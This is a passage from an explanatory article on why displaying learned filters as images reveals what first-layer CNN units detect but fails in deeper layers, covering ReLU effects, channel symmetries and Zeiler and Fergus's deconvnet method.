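# Why visualising filters stops being informative in deeper layers of convolutional networks

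## Convolutional filters and why the first layer can be read as pictures

A convolutional neural network processes images, usually to identify what is in them, by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a set of small arrays of numbers, called filters, at every position of its input. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them on a large collection of labelled photographs so that the network's answers match the labels as often as possible.

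A filter is an array of numbers, as is a digital picture, so anyone with a copy of the network can display its filters as images. In the first layer, these images show coloured stripes, edges and blobs, and a viewer can tell from each one roughly what kind of image patch makes the filter respond. For deeper layers, such images are almost useless, so researchers instead record which input images make a deep filter respond, or compute images that do. Displaying the filters works in the first layer for reasons specific enough that one can check whether they hold in any other layer.

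### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, compare the channels to the left and right tracks of a stereo recording, which are also different views of the same data.

A filter has a small height and width but spans every channel of its input. A typical first-layer filter is 5×5×3 and holds 75 numbers, called weights, in three 5×5 grids, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a kernel slice, though much of the literature uses "kernel" for both a slice and the whole filter. To apply the filter at one position, the layer computes a dot product by multiplying each weight by the input number under it and adding up the 75 products. Dumoulin and Visin note that running each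 slice over its own channel and then adding the three resulting maps gives the same result. The operation is linear, so doubling the input doubles the sum, and the sum for two superimposed images equals the sums for each image added together.

The layer then adds a bias to the weighted sum, a constant learned for that filter during training, and passes the total through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the activation at that position. A negative bias therefore acts as a threshold, because a weighted sum too small to overcome it becomes zero.

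The filter then moves by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and the layer repeats the calculation. The activations at all positions form a grid, which is one output channel. A layer with 96 filters has 96 output channels, and the next layer takes those 96 channels as input, just as the first layer took red, green and blue. Researchers usually call an output channel together with its filter a unit.

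Every position uses the same weights. Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a chapter of course notes, works out what this saves in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time over an image 227 pixels wide, so each one fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down. With 96 filters that makes 290,400 activations. If each had its own 363 weights (11×11×3) and its own bias, the layer would need more than 105 million parameters. With sharing, it needs 34,848 weights and 96 biases. The saving makes training practical, and it also helps anyone who wants to look at the layer, because 96 small pictures show every weight in it. (The original paper gives the image width as 224, for which the division does not come out even. The Stanford notes offer a guess: three extra pixels of zero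 padding that the paper does not mention.)

Many networks put pooling steps between their convolutional layers. Max pooling, the most common kind, slides a window over each channel and keeps only the largest activation in it. This shrinks the grid and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image. AlexNet uses 3×3 windows spaced two positions apart. Pooling has no weights to visualise.

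The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can affect it. In the first layer this is the patch under the filter, and it grows in later layers. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the rule for a network without branches: a layer whose window is k positions wide adds k − 1 times the product of all the strides below it. In AlexNet, the first convolution has a receptive field 11 pixels wide. The pooling step after it has a window of 3, with a stride of 4 below it, and adds 2 × 4 = 8. The second convolution has a window of 5, with strides of 4 and 2 below it, and adds 4 × 8 = 32, which makes 51. By the fifth convolutional layer the receptive field is 163 pixels wide, as reported in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018). The last pooling step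 brings it to 195, most of the width of the image.

These are outer limits. Pixels near the centre of the region reach the unit by more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence on the unit follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that the effective region occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

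### AlexNet's first layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The correct class was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. The first layer has the 96 filters of 11×11×3 counted above.

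Displaying a filter as a picture requires rescaling its weights, which can be negative, so that the lowest becomes black and the highest becomes full brightness. The filter's three slices then serve as the red, green and blue channels of an 11×11 colour image. Pospisil and colleagues, who printed all 96 filters, rescaled each one separately to bring out its structure. This hides differences in strength, because a filter with tiny weights looks as vivid as one with large weights.

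Many of the pictures show an edge or a few parallel light and dark bars, at various angles and widths. Others show soft blobs or stripes of opposed colours. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, lists blue against orange and pink against green. The two kinds of filter seem to be divided between the two graphics processors over which Krizhevsky and colleagues had to spread the network. Each processor held half of the filters, and the first 48 are the ones that respond selectively to orientation. The simulations in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* used only those 48 because of this selectivity.

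The barred filters resemble Gabor functions, which *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) describes as a wave under a Gaussian window. Their values oscillate in one direction, stay nearly constant in the perpendicular direction and fade with distance from the centre. Neuroscientists use the same functions to model simple cells in the primary visual cortex, many of which respond to bars or edges at one angle. Learned filters can match Gabor functions closely. In *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, first-layer filters had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the Gabor functions fitted to them, although that network had an extra filtering step before the first layer, which kept blob-like filters out of it.

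*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) tested networks with layers whose filters were restricted to Gabor functions. These networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on several datasets, and sometimes beat it. Describing a filter as "bars of this width at this angle" therefore probably leaves out little that matters for classification.

There is less agreement about why training keeps producing these shapes. The usual explanation is that photographs are full of edges, so filters matched to edges are useful for describing them. Hadji and Wildes instead derive the shapes from convolution itself. Waves are the functions that convolution only rescales, and a wave confined to a small window is a Gabor-like filter. They cite work by Linsker from 1986 in which training on random noise produced such filters, a result that is hard to explain by the edges in photographs. If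 they are right, an orderly first layer is rather weak evidence about what a particular network has learned from its images. Shahroudnejad's survey supports this view, stating that first-layer filters always contain oriented edges and, for colour input, opposed colours, whatever the architecture or the data. "Always" is too strong, since badly trained networks are an exception, but the first layers of different networks do look much alike.

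### Why the picture shows what the filter detects

Write the weights of a filter as one long list w, and the pixel values of an image patch, in the same order, as a list x. For AlexNet each list has 363 entries. The weighted sum is the dot product w·x, and a standard identity rewrites it as

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and θ is the angle between them when both are treated as arrows in 363-dimensional space. Since |w| is fixed for a given filter, only cos θ can vary among patches with the same |x|. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the arrows point the same way, which means that x is a positive multiple of w and the patch has the same pattern as the filter. A first-layer filter printed as an image therefore shows the input that the filter responds to most strongly, apart from overall brightness and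 contrast.

For example, consider a 3×3 filter for a single grey channel, with three identical rows of (−1, 0, 1) and no bias. Displayed as an image, it is dark on the left, grey in the middle and bright on the right. When it is applied to a patch whose columns have brightness 0, 0.5 and 1, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0.5) + (1 × 1) = 1, for a total response of 3. If the patch is rotated by ninety degrees, brightness is constant along each row, so the contributions from −1 and 1 cancel and the response is 0.

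No patch of the same contrast can produce a response above 3. The filter's weights add up to zero, so subtracting 0.5 from every pixel doesn't change the response. Each row of the patch then becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which is half the filter's row. The adjusted patch has a length of about 1.22 and the filter has a length of about 2.45. The product of these lengths is 3, the largest response the formula allows.

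Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly subtracted the training-set mean from each pixel before the image entered the network. Zero then represents an average pixel, and a pixel darker than average matches a negative weight. Without such a step, no patch could be proportional to a filter with both positive and negative weights, because raw pixel values are never negative.

Colour filters can be read the same way. Suppose that in the left half of a filter the red and green weights are 0.5 and the blue weights are −1, and that in the right half all the signs are reversed. The filter's picture is yellowish on the left and blue on the right. The three weights at every pixel add up to zero, so a black-and-white edge gives no response, wherever it falls, while a boundary between yellow and blue gives a strong one. A viewer can see from the picture that the filter detects a change of colour.

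The filter's own pattern gives the largest response only among patches of equal length. Shahroudnejad writes that the inner product is largest when the two vectors are the same, but this is false without a limit on length, since doubling the contrast of a patch doubles the response. With the 3×3 filter, a faint edge with columns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has exactly the filter's pattern and gives 0.6. A single white pixel in the right-hand column of an otherwise black patch looks much less like the filter and gives 1. The print therefore shows the pattern that produces the largest response for a given amount of contrast. Many other patches also produce some response, and a few produce a larger one than a pale version of the right pattern does.

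The patch with the largest weighted sum also has the largest activation after the bias and ReLU, as long as at least one response exceeds the ReLU's threshold. The bias adds the same constant to every response, so it does not change their order. The ReLU can set many low responses to zero, but it never puts a lower response above a higher one.

### What the pictures are good for, and where they fall short

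People who train networks look at the first-layer filters mainly to check whether training worked. AlexNet's initial weights were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a filter with such weights looks like coloured static. After successful training, the filters usually look smooth. Remaining static can mean that training stopped too early, or that the regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights) was too weak and the network fitted accidental details of its training images. The check is rough, because a network whose first layer looks clean can still have problems in later layers.

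Small filters are hard to read even in the first layer. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, attribute the legibility of AlexNet's filters partly to their size, since 11×11 pixels are enough to make a pattern visible. VGG16, a network from 2014, has 3×3 filters in its first layer. Nine pixels can show that one side is brighter, that the middle differs from the rim, or that the whole filter has a tint. They can't show a wave with several bars, and two edges that differ by ten degrees look nearly the same. The dot-product argument still applies to VGG16, so each picture shows the filter's preferred input, but that input is too small to show much detail.

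A picture of a filter, at any size, does not show the threshold. With a bias of −2, the 3×3 filter's response to the strong edge falls from 3 to 1, and its responses to the faint edge and the single white pixel are both 0, but the picture stays the same. It shows which pattern suits the filter best, but not how good the match must be before the unit becomes active, or how often that happens in real photographs. The pictures also leave out a step in AlexNet. Before the second layer reads an activation, the network divides it by a quantity that grows with the squared activations of the filter and its four neighbours in the list, so the value that gets through depends partly on the other filters' activations.

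The first layer can still be read as pictures. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' explanation of why AlexNet's creators printed only that layer comes down to two conditions. First, the inputs have a known visual meaning. The channels are red, green and blue, so each weight stands for a definite colour at a definite place, unlike the weights in deeper layers. Second, only one linear step lies between the image and the filter's weighted sum, so the weights apply to the pixels themselves and the best-matching patch is a copy of the filter.

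## What goes wrong from the second layer onward

AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters of 5×5. Each filter takes input from only 48 of the first layer's 96 channels, those on the same graphics processor. A colour image has only three channels, so a second-layer filter has to be shown as 48 separate greyscale images, one per input channel. The whole layer takes 256 × 48 = 12,288 images.

*filter visualization*, a demonstration notebook for the Caffe library, prints the layer this way but shows only the first 48 filters. Each filter is a row of 48 tiles, one per channel, so there are already 2,304 tiles. *Cs231n Visualizing Convnets*, a repost of Stanford's course notes, calls AlexNet's second-layer weights less interpretable than those of the first layer, but still smooth and free of noise. The check for failed training therefore still works. But someone who could see that a first-layer filter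 detects a slanted edge can now say only that a tile is lighter at the bottom left, not what the light corner stands for.

The later layers have many more slices. AlexNet's last three convolutional layers have 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3×3 (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*). *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters.

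| Layer | Filters | Channels each filter reads | Slice size | Slices in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 1st | 96 | 3 | 11×11 | 288 |
| AlexNet, 2nd | 256 | 48 | 5×5 | 12,288 |
| AlexNet, 3rd | 384 | 256 | 3×3 | 98,304 |
| AlexNet, 4th | 384 | 192 | 3×3 | 73,728 |
| AlexNet, 5th | 256 | 192 | 3×3 | 49,152 |
| VGG-16, 1st | 64 | 3 | 3×3 | 192 |
| VGG-16, each of the last five | 512 | 512 | 3×3 | 262,144 |

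At one second per slice, a reader would need about 73 hours to look through one of VGG-16's last five layers.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) printed random filter slices from all layers of VGG networks and of ResNet and DenseNet, two later families of image classifiers. They found no discernible structure in the slices, and they call the meaning of deep filter weights an open question. The lack of structure isn't just a result of viewing slices separately, because the red slice of a barred AlexNet filter would still show the bars if printed alone in grey. Several things change between the first layer and the later ones.

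### Channels without a colour

In the second layer, the seventeenth slice of a filter corresponds to whatever the seventeenth first-layer filter detects, but its values don't show what that is. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues write that in hidden layers "the meaning of the channels is lost". Yu and colleagues see no direct way to show a filter from a higher layer in pixel space, because its inputs are not pixels.

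Two small networks can have the same second-layer filter, which multiplies channel 1 by 1 and channel 2 by −1 and adds the results. In network A, the first layer works on brightness in 2×2-pixel patches. Channel 1 subtracts the left column from the right one, and channel 2 subtracts the top row from the bottom one. A patch with a black left column (0) and a white right column (1) gives 2 in channel 1 and 0 in channel 2, so the second-layer unit outputs 2.

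In network B's first layer, channel 1 adds up red minus green over the four pixels, and channel 2 adds up blue minus green. The black-and-white patch now gives 0, and a plain red patch gives 4 instead of the 0 it gives in network A. The second-layer filter prints as one white tile and one black tile in both networks, but it detects a vertical edge in A and red in B.

Filters beyond the first layer are hard to read because their input channels lack a known meaning, such as a colour or a type of atom. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that scores how well a drug molecule fits a protein. Its input is a three-dimensional grid with 35 channels, one for each type of atom. The 32 first-layer filters have 1,120 slices in total, far more than AlexNet's first layer, but the researchers could still read them.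 Some filters concentrate on atoms of the protein and others on atoms of the drug, and rare types such as metals get low weights throughout. According to Hochuli and colleagues, this works only in the first layer, where each channel corresponds directly to a type of atom.

Positions lose some of their meaning too. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the nine weights of a slice read activations that lie 16 image pixels apart, and Yu and colleagues give each of those activations a receptive field 164 pixels wide. The regions behind two neighbouring weights therefore share 148 of their 164 columns. A slice that is bright on the left and dark on the right does prefer its feature on the left, but "left" is a loose term when both sides draw on mostly the same pixels. (The overlap is less severe in practice, since pixels near the edge of a receptive field have little influence.)

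Negative weights also change meaning. In AlexNet's first layer, a negative weight matches a dark pixel, but the second layer's input activations are never negative, so they cannot match a negative weight. Suppose a filter has a weight of 3 on one channel and −4 on another. By the dot-product rule, the best input of length 1 is (0.6, −0.8), with a response of 5. Since an activation of −0.8 cannot occur, the best input of that length is actually (1, 0), with a response of 3. The weight with the largest magnitude therefore marks a feature that has to be absent for the strongest response. Even if a reader knew what every channel stood for, the print would no longer be a copy of the preferred input.

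### Arbitrary order and arbitrary size

Unlike an image's red, green and blue channels, a layer's learned channels have an arbitrary order that depends on the random weights at the start of training. Swapping two filters in one layer, along with the corresponding slices of every filter in the next, does not change the network's output. For example, activations of 2 and 5 with weights of 3 and −1 give 6 − 5 = 1. After the swap, activations of 5 and 2 with weights of −1 and 3 give −5 + 6 = 1.

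The units in a layer of n units can be arranged in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), each giving an equivalent network. 1Cademy's *Weight Space Symmetry* gives the total for m such layers as (n!)^m. A VGG-16 layer with 512 channels has 512! orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

The order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the first-layer filters leaves each of their pictures unchanged, but it also reorders the slices in the picture of every second-layer filter, and the same happens between later layers. A reader therefore cannot learn from experience what the seventeenth slice means, because the seventeenth channel will be something else in another network. Showing three channels at a time as red, green and blue does not help, because the colours would depend on the numbering. Comparing two trained networks weight by weight requires first matching their units, a problem that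 *Git Re-Basin* (2022) addresses in order to merge separately trained models. Positions within a slice are not arbitrary, because left and right still follow the layout of the image.

The size of the weights has a similar freedom, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, as in ReLU(10x) = 10 ReLU(x). If a filter's weights and bias are multiplied by 10, and all the weights applied to its channel are divided by 10, every later activation stays the same. Suppose that channels P and Q both have an activation of 1, and that a filter applies weights of 2 and 0.5 to them, so P contributes 2 and Q contributes 0.5. Rescaling P in this way raises its activation to 10 and lowers the weight applied to it to 0.2. P still contributes 2, but its slice of the filter now looks fainter than Q's, so a reader who judges by brightness will wrongly rank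 Q above P.

Both freedoms are exact in VGG-16. In AlexNet they are only approximate for the first two layers, because those layers normalise each activation using neighbouring activations. Simonyan and Zisserman tried this normalisation but left it out of their deeper networks because it did not improve accuracy.

In practice, training partly constrains the scale. VGG-16's training included a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Let a² be the sum of the squares of a channel's incoming weights, and b² the same sum for its outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c changes their part of the penalty to c²a² + b²/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. With a = 1 and b = 4, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones lowers the penalty from 17 to 8. A fully trained network should therefore come near this balance,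 and extreme cases like the factor of 10 are probably rare. But the balance applies to a channel's outgoing weights as a group, and each weight's effect still depends on how large the activation it multiplies usually is. Measuring that requires running the network on images.

### What ReLU does to a stack of filters

Without the ReLUs, the unknown channels would be no obstacle, because one could always work back to the pixels. Consider two neighbouring pixels and two first-layer filters, (−1, 1) and (1, 1). A second-layer filter multiplies the first result by 2 and the second by 1. In a purely linear network, the two layers together equal a single filter:

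2 × (−1, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (−1, 3)

For pixel values of 1 and 2, the first-layer filters give 1 and 3, and the second layer gives 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Applying the combined filter directly to the pixels also gives −1 + 6 = 5.

The same multiplication works for any number of linear layers. Two layers of 3×3 filters combine into a 5×5 filter and three into a 7×7 filter, which can be shown in colour because the first layer's inputs are red, green and blue. If VGG-16 had no ReLUs and used average pooling instead of max pooling, each unit in its last convolutional layer could be shown exactly as a picture 196 pixels wide. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 6 Notebook* shows the simplest case, a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Its 10 × 784 weights can be displayed as ten 28×28-pixel pictures, one for each digit. According to the notebook, second-layer weights are harder to visualise once a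 network has a hidden layer.

The individual slices in a deep linear network would mean even less than they do in a real, nonlinear one. Besides reordering and rescaling channels, one could replace them with any invertible mixture of themselves and have the next layer undo the mixing. The slices could therefore look like almost anything, and only the product of the layers would be readable.

A deep linear network would also be pointless, since one layer could do the same work. Simonyan and Zisserman compare three 3×3 layers of C channels, which need 27C² weights, with a single 7×7 layer, which needs 49C². They describe the stack as a 7×7 filter forced into three factors "with non-linearity injected in between", and they count the extra ReLUs as an advantage. One of their comparisons supports this, since adding three layers of 1×1 filters, each followed by a ReLU, lowered the error of a 13-layer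 network even though 1×1 filters take in no additional part of the image. So the ReLUs, which prevent the layers' weights from simply being multiplied together, also help make the network accurate.

Putting the ReLUs back into the two-pixel example shows why the layers' weights can no longer be multiplied into a single filter. For pixels of 1 and 2, both first-layer results are positive, and the output is still 5. For pixels of 2 and 1, the first-layer results are −1 and 3. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 3, whereas the combined filter (−1, 3) gives 1. Because only the second channel is on for this patch, the same weights that amount to the pixel-space filter (−1, 3) for the first patch amount to (1, 1) for this one.

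This holds for ReLU networks in general. An image switches some activations on and leaves others at zero, and as long as that pattern stays the same, the network is linear (apart from constants that come from the biases). Each unit therefore has an effective filter for that image, given by the gradient, which is the rate at which the unit's output changes as each pixel changes. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe the calculation, which runs backwards through the layers and multiplies by 1 wherever the activation was positive and by 0 wherever it was not. Max pooling adds a further dependence on the image, since it passes on whichever activation is largest.

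A unit in VGG-16's second layer takes 3×3×64 = 576 activations as input, so in theory it has 2⁵⁷⁶ on/off patterns, a number with 174 digits. Most of these patterns cannot occur, because all 576 activations are computed from the same 5×5 patch of the image, which contains only 75 numbers (5×5 pixels × 3 colour channels). The patterns that can occur still give far too many effective filters to print, and units in deeper layers have even more.

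One might hope that multiplying the weights and ignoring the ReLUs would at least give a useful average. Sometimes it does, but it can also fail completely. Take the 3×3 filter with three rows of (−1, 0, 1), which responds to edges that are bright on the right, and a second filter with all the signs reversed, which responds to edges that are bright on the left. Let a second-layer unit add the two channels, each with a weight of 1. If x is the weighted sum for the first filter, the unit computes

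ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

It outputs 3 for a full-contrast edge of either kind and 0 for a uniform patch, so it is a good detector of vertical edges. But when the weights are multiplied and the results added, every −1 cancels a 1, and the combined picture is uniformly grey.

The second-layer weights alone are no better. They appear as two equally bright tiles, which suggests that the unit responds most strongly when both channels are active at once. No image can activate both, because x and −x are never both positive.

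Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, found this cancellation in InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Some of its units respond where fine texture on one side meets coarse texture on the other. Boundary detectors in the next layer combine such units facing in both directions, so they respond whichever side has the fine texture. A fine-texture unit two layers below a boundary detector can excite it in one place and inhibit it in another. Multiplying the weights through adds these two effects, which largely cancel, so the resulting picture wrongly suggests that fine texture hardly matters to the boundary detector.

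### Too many slices, with too little in each

Even if a reader knew the meaning of every channel and had dealt with the ReLUs, the number and size of the slices would remain a problem. In *Convolutional Neural Networks (cont.)*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Queensland, Ye gives size as the reason that deeper filters are not very interesting to look at. Simonyan and Zisserman chose 3×3 because it is the smallest size that can distinguish left from right, up from down, and the centre from its surroundings. If a viewer can tell apart three shades (dark, grey and bright), nine cells allow 3⁹ = 19,683 different pictures. A late VGG-16 layer has 262,144 slices, about 13 for every distinguishable picture. Many slices applied to quite different channels must therefore look the same.

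A filter in one of these layers also adds up the contributions of 512 slices. If the strongest slice contributes 1 and each of the other 511 contributes 0.01, the strongest provides only 16% of the total of 6.11. The other 84% comes from slices whose tiles look blank beside it. Voss and colleagues, who usually study only the largest weights, say they do not know how much of a unit's behaviour depends on the many small ones. They suspect that the small weights could matter most for units that respond to several unrelated things.

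They name three barriers to reading hidden weights: missing context, indirect interactions, and dimensionality and scale. By context they mean knowing what the units at both ends of a weight represent. This context is missing when channels don't correspond to colours, which is also why reordering the channels does so much harm. If each channel had a reliable label, its place in the list would not matter. Dimensionality and scale mean there are too many connections to look at.

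The problem of indirect interactions matches the trouble with ReLU less closely. The units whose relation one wants to understand often lie several layers apart, so no single array of weights connects them. In a linear network, multiplying the weights of successive layers together would remove this problem completely. It persists because of the ReLUs, as the boundary detectors show.

Rescaling is separate from the three barriers, but it can make the largest weights a poor place to start. Looking at them first is reasonable when the input channels have activations of similar size. Otherwise, a better measure is each weight multiplied by the typical activation of its input channel, which requires data as well as weights.

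### What a billion slices can show

Software can analyse far more slices than a person can look at. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected 1,464,797,156 slices of 3×3 from 21,436 layers of 647 trained networks, covering 11 kinds of task and 71 datasets, including medical scans, seismic data and astronomical images. Gavrikov and Keuper treated each slice as a list of nine numbers and applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which the slices vary most. Every slice is the average slice plus a weighted sum of these patterns, of which there are at most nine.

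To compare shapes, they first divided each slice by its largest absolute weight, which removes the arbitrary scale. They also pooled the slices regardless of which channel each one applies to, so the order of the channels has no effect. Their results on shape therefore avoid two of the problems a human reader faces, but leave out the connections between units.

Deep slices are not random, even though they look it. Gavrikov and Keuper measured the variety within a layer by an entropy, which is close to 0 if one pattern accounts for nearly all the variation and reaches about 0.95 if all nine patterns count equally, as they do for random numbers. The entropy averaged 0.69 over all layers and fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. That is equivalent to a drop from between five and six equally important patterns to about three. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in ordinary slices,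 but there is evidently a regularity across thousands of them that the eye misses.

Some of the regularity is a sign of waste. On average, 12% of the slices in a layer had all nine weights close to zero, and in about a tenth of the layers more than half did. Large networks that the researchers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small, easy images, had deep layers in which nearly all slices were scaled copies of one pattern. Networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading images had more varied slices and almost no empty ones in their deeper layers. These figures can help someone decide whether a layer has trained properly or could be smaller. The count of empty slices needs some caution because it depends on the absolute size of the weights. Rescaling a channel can push the slices applied to it below the threshold without changing what the network does.

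The distribution of slices also varied little between tasks or kinds of image. The main exceptions were medical networks, which had many nearly empty layers, and discriminators (networks trained to tell generated images from real ones), whose slices looked almost random. Gavrikov and Keuper take the overall similarity as a reason to think that a network can be pre-trained on almost any large and varied dataset. But if networks trained on photographs and on seismic data have much the same mix of slices, we can learn little about what a unit detects from the shape of its slices.

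The evidence is limited because more than half of the networks were ImageNet classifiers. The comparison also treats each of the nine patterns separately, so it could miss differences in how they combine within a slice. Gavrikov and Keuper tried removing the degenerate layers to see whether these had caused the differences between networks, but found no clear relationship, which they attributed to the lack of well-founded thresholds.

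A larger collection could not make up for the discarded connections. If the slices of a VGG-16 layer were shuffled at random, so that each filter applied its slices to the wrong channels, the entropy, the share of empty slices and the distribution of patterns would stay the same, because they depend only on which slices the layer contains. The network's accuracy would almost certainly collapse.

A slice that is uninformative alone still contains information, because the weights and the layout of the network together determine every activation for every possible image, including what a deep unit detects. Voss and colleagues compare the weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program, which determine everything the program does but lack the names that would let a person follow it. When they partly recombined the slices, by compressing the many input channels of some deep InceptionV1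 filters into three and displaying those as red, green and blue, orderly spatial patterns appeared. To interpret the colours, a researcher still has to find out what the units in the layer below respond to.

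## Tracing activations back to the image: Zeiler and Fergus, 2013

A researcher who cannot interpret a deep unit's weights can still run the network and see which images make the unit respond. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this for a network closely modelled on AlexNet. At the time, they wrote, people mostly visualised only the first layer. Their paper helped to shift attention from weights to activations. They collected the image patches that excite a unit most and used a "deconvolutional network" (deconvnet) to trace each activation back through the layers to the pixels.

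### The nine strongest patches

Zeiler and Fergus ran the trained network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found a unit's nine highest activations. For each one, they cropped the image to the unit's receptive field. The resulting patches are known as dataset examples. Zeiler and Fergus cite earlier work by Donahue and colleagues that identified patches in the same way.

The patches avoid most of the problems that make deep weights unreadable. Reordering or rescaling the channels does not change which nine patches rank highest, and the ranking includes the effect of the ReLUs because the whole network runs. Viewers also do not need to know what each channel represents, because the patches are pieces of photographs.

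Nine patches are more informative than one. A single patch of a dog on a lawn doesn't show whether the unit responds to the dog, its fur or the lawn. With nine, readers can look for what the patches share, since whatever varies between them probably makes little difference to the unit. Nine patches can still be confusing, though. Zeiler and Fergus show a fifth-layer unit whose patches seem to have little in common, and only the deconvnet's pictures suggested that it responds to the grass behind the various objects. Later experiments tested how well people can predict a unit's responses from such patches.

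### From an activation back to the pixels

Before the backward pass can start, the image has to go forward through the network. At every max-pooling step, the program records which position in each window held the largest activation. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. They then keep the one activation they want to explain, set all the others in its layer to zero, and work downwards. Each layer takes up to three operations:

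1. Unpooling, where the layer has a pooling step: each value goes back to the position that the switch recorded, and the other positions in the window get zero.
2. ReLU: negative values become zero, because the activations being reconstructed were never negative.
3. Transposed filtering: the weights that combined many inputs into one number on the way up now spread one number out over all those inputs. In practice, this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and convolving again.

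The result becomes the input for the layer below, and the process ends at the pixels.

For example, suppose a row of five pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A first-layer filter of (−1, 1) gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Max pooling over pairs reduces this to 1, 0, and a switch records that the 1 came from the second position. A second-layer unit multiplies this channel by 2, so its first activation is 2.

On the way back, the transposed second-layer filter multiplies this 2 by the same weight, giving 4. Unpooling puts the 4 in the second position, giving 0, 4, 0, 0. The transposed first-layer filter then places a copy of (−1, 1), multiplied by 4, at that position. The final picture is 0, −4, 4, 0, 0, with a dark pixel beside a bright one where the image has its edge. For an image of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the unit's activation is still 2, but the switch records the first position, so the picture becomes −4,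 4, 0, 0, 0.

Suppose the unit also has a weight of −3 on a second channel. The transposed filter sends −6 to that channel, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The picture therefore leaves out features that directly inhibit the unit, even if their weights are the largest in magnitude.

The deconvnet still uses the deep weights, but it combines each one with the weights of every layer below it, which turn a channel number into a pattern of pixels. The switches tie the result to one particular image. The deconvnet is therefore similar to the gradient, which gives a unit's effective filter for an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which used gradients to map the pixels that matter for a class, established this connection. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat the ReLUs.

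### What the pictures showed

The first layer needs no deconvnet, because its filters can be viewed directly as images. In the second layer, Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Fourth-layer units responded to more class-specific features, such as dog faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer units responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. The nine deconvnet pictures for a unit usually resembled each other more than the nine image patches they came from.

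Zeiler and Fergus also applied the method to AlexNet itself and found two faults. Its first-layer filters were a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer visualisations showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling too sparsely. With AlexNet's first-layer stride of 4, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels produce the same sequence of activations as stripes that repeat every 20. With a stride of 2, they produce different sequences.

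Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2, and used a stride of 2 in the second layer. The new second-layer pictures had no visible aliasing. On the validation images, the correct class was missing from the top five predictions 16.5% of the time, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet. Combining six networks gave an error of 14.8% on the test images, compared with 15.3% for the AlexNet variant that won in 2012, which was trained with extra data.

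This is good evidence that the pictures were useful, though they may not account for all of the gain. The new network also stopped splitting later layers between two processors, as AlexNet had done, and that change could have helped by itself. The first fault was visible in ordinary prints of the first-layer filters, and only the aliasing was found through the deconvnet.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures with an occlusion test. They slid a grey square across an image and recorded, for each position, the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the strongest fifth-layer unit. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that unit's picture showed the dog's face, and covering the face sharply reduced both numbers. When the face was covered but a ball was still visible, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to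 lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The most active unit therefore does not always respond to the feature that matters most for the classification. Because the test uses no backward pass, it provides independent evidence about where a unit's feature lies, but it cannot confirm the fine detail in the pictures.

### How little the picture depends on the unit

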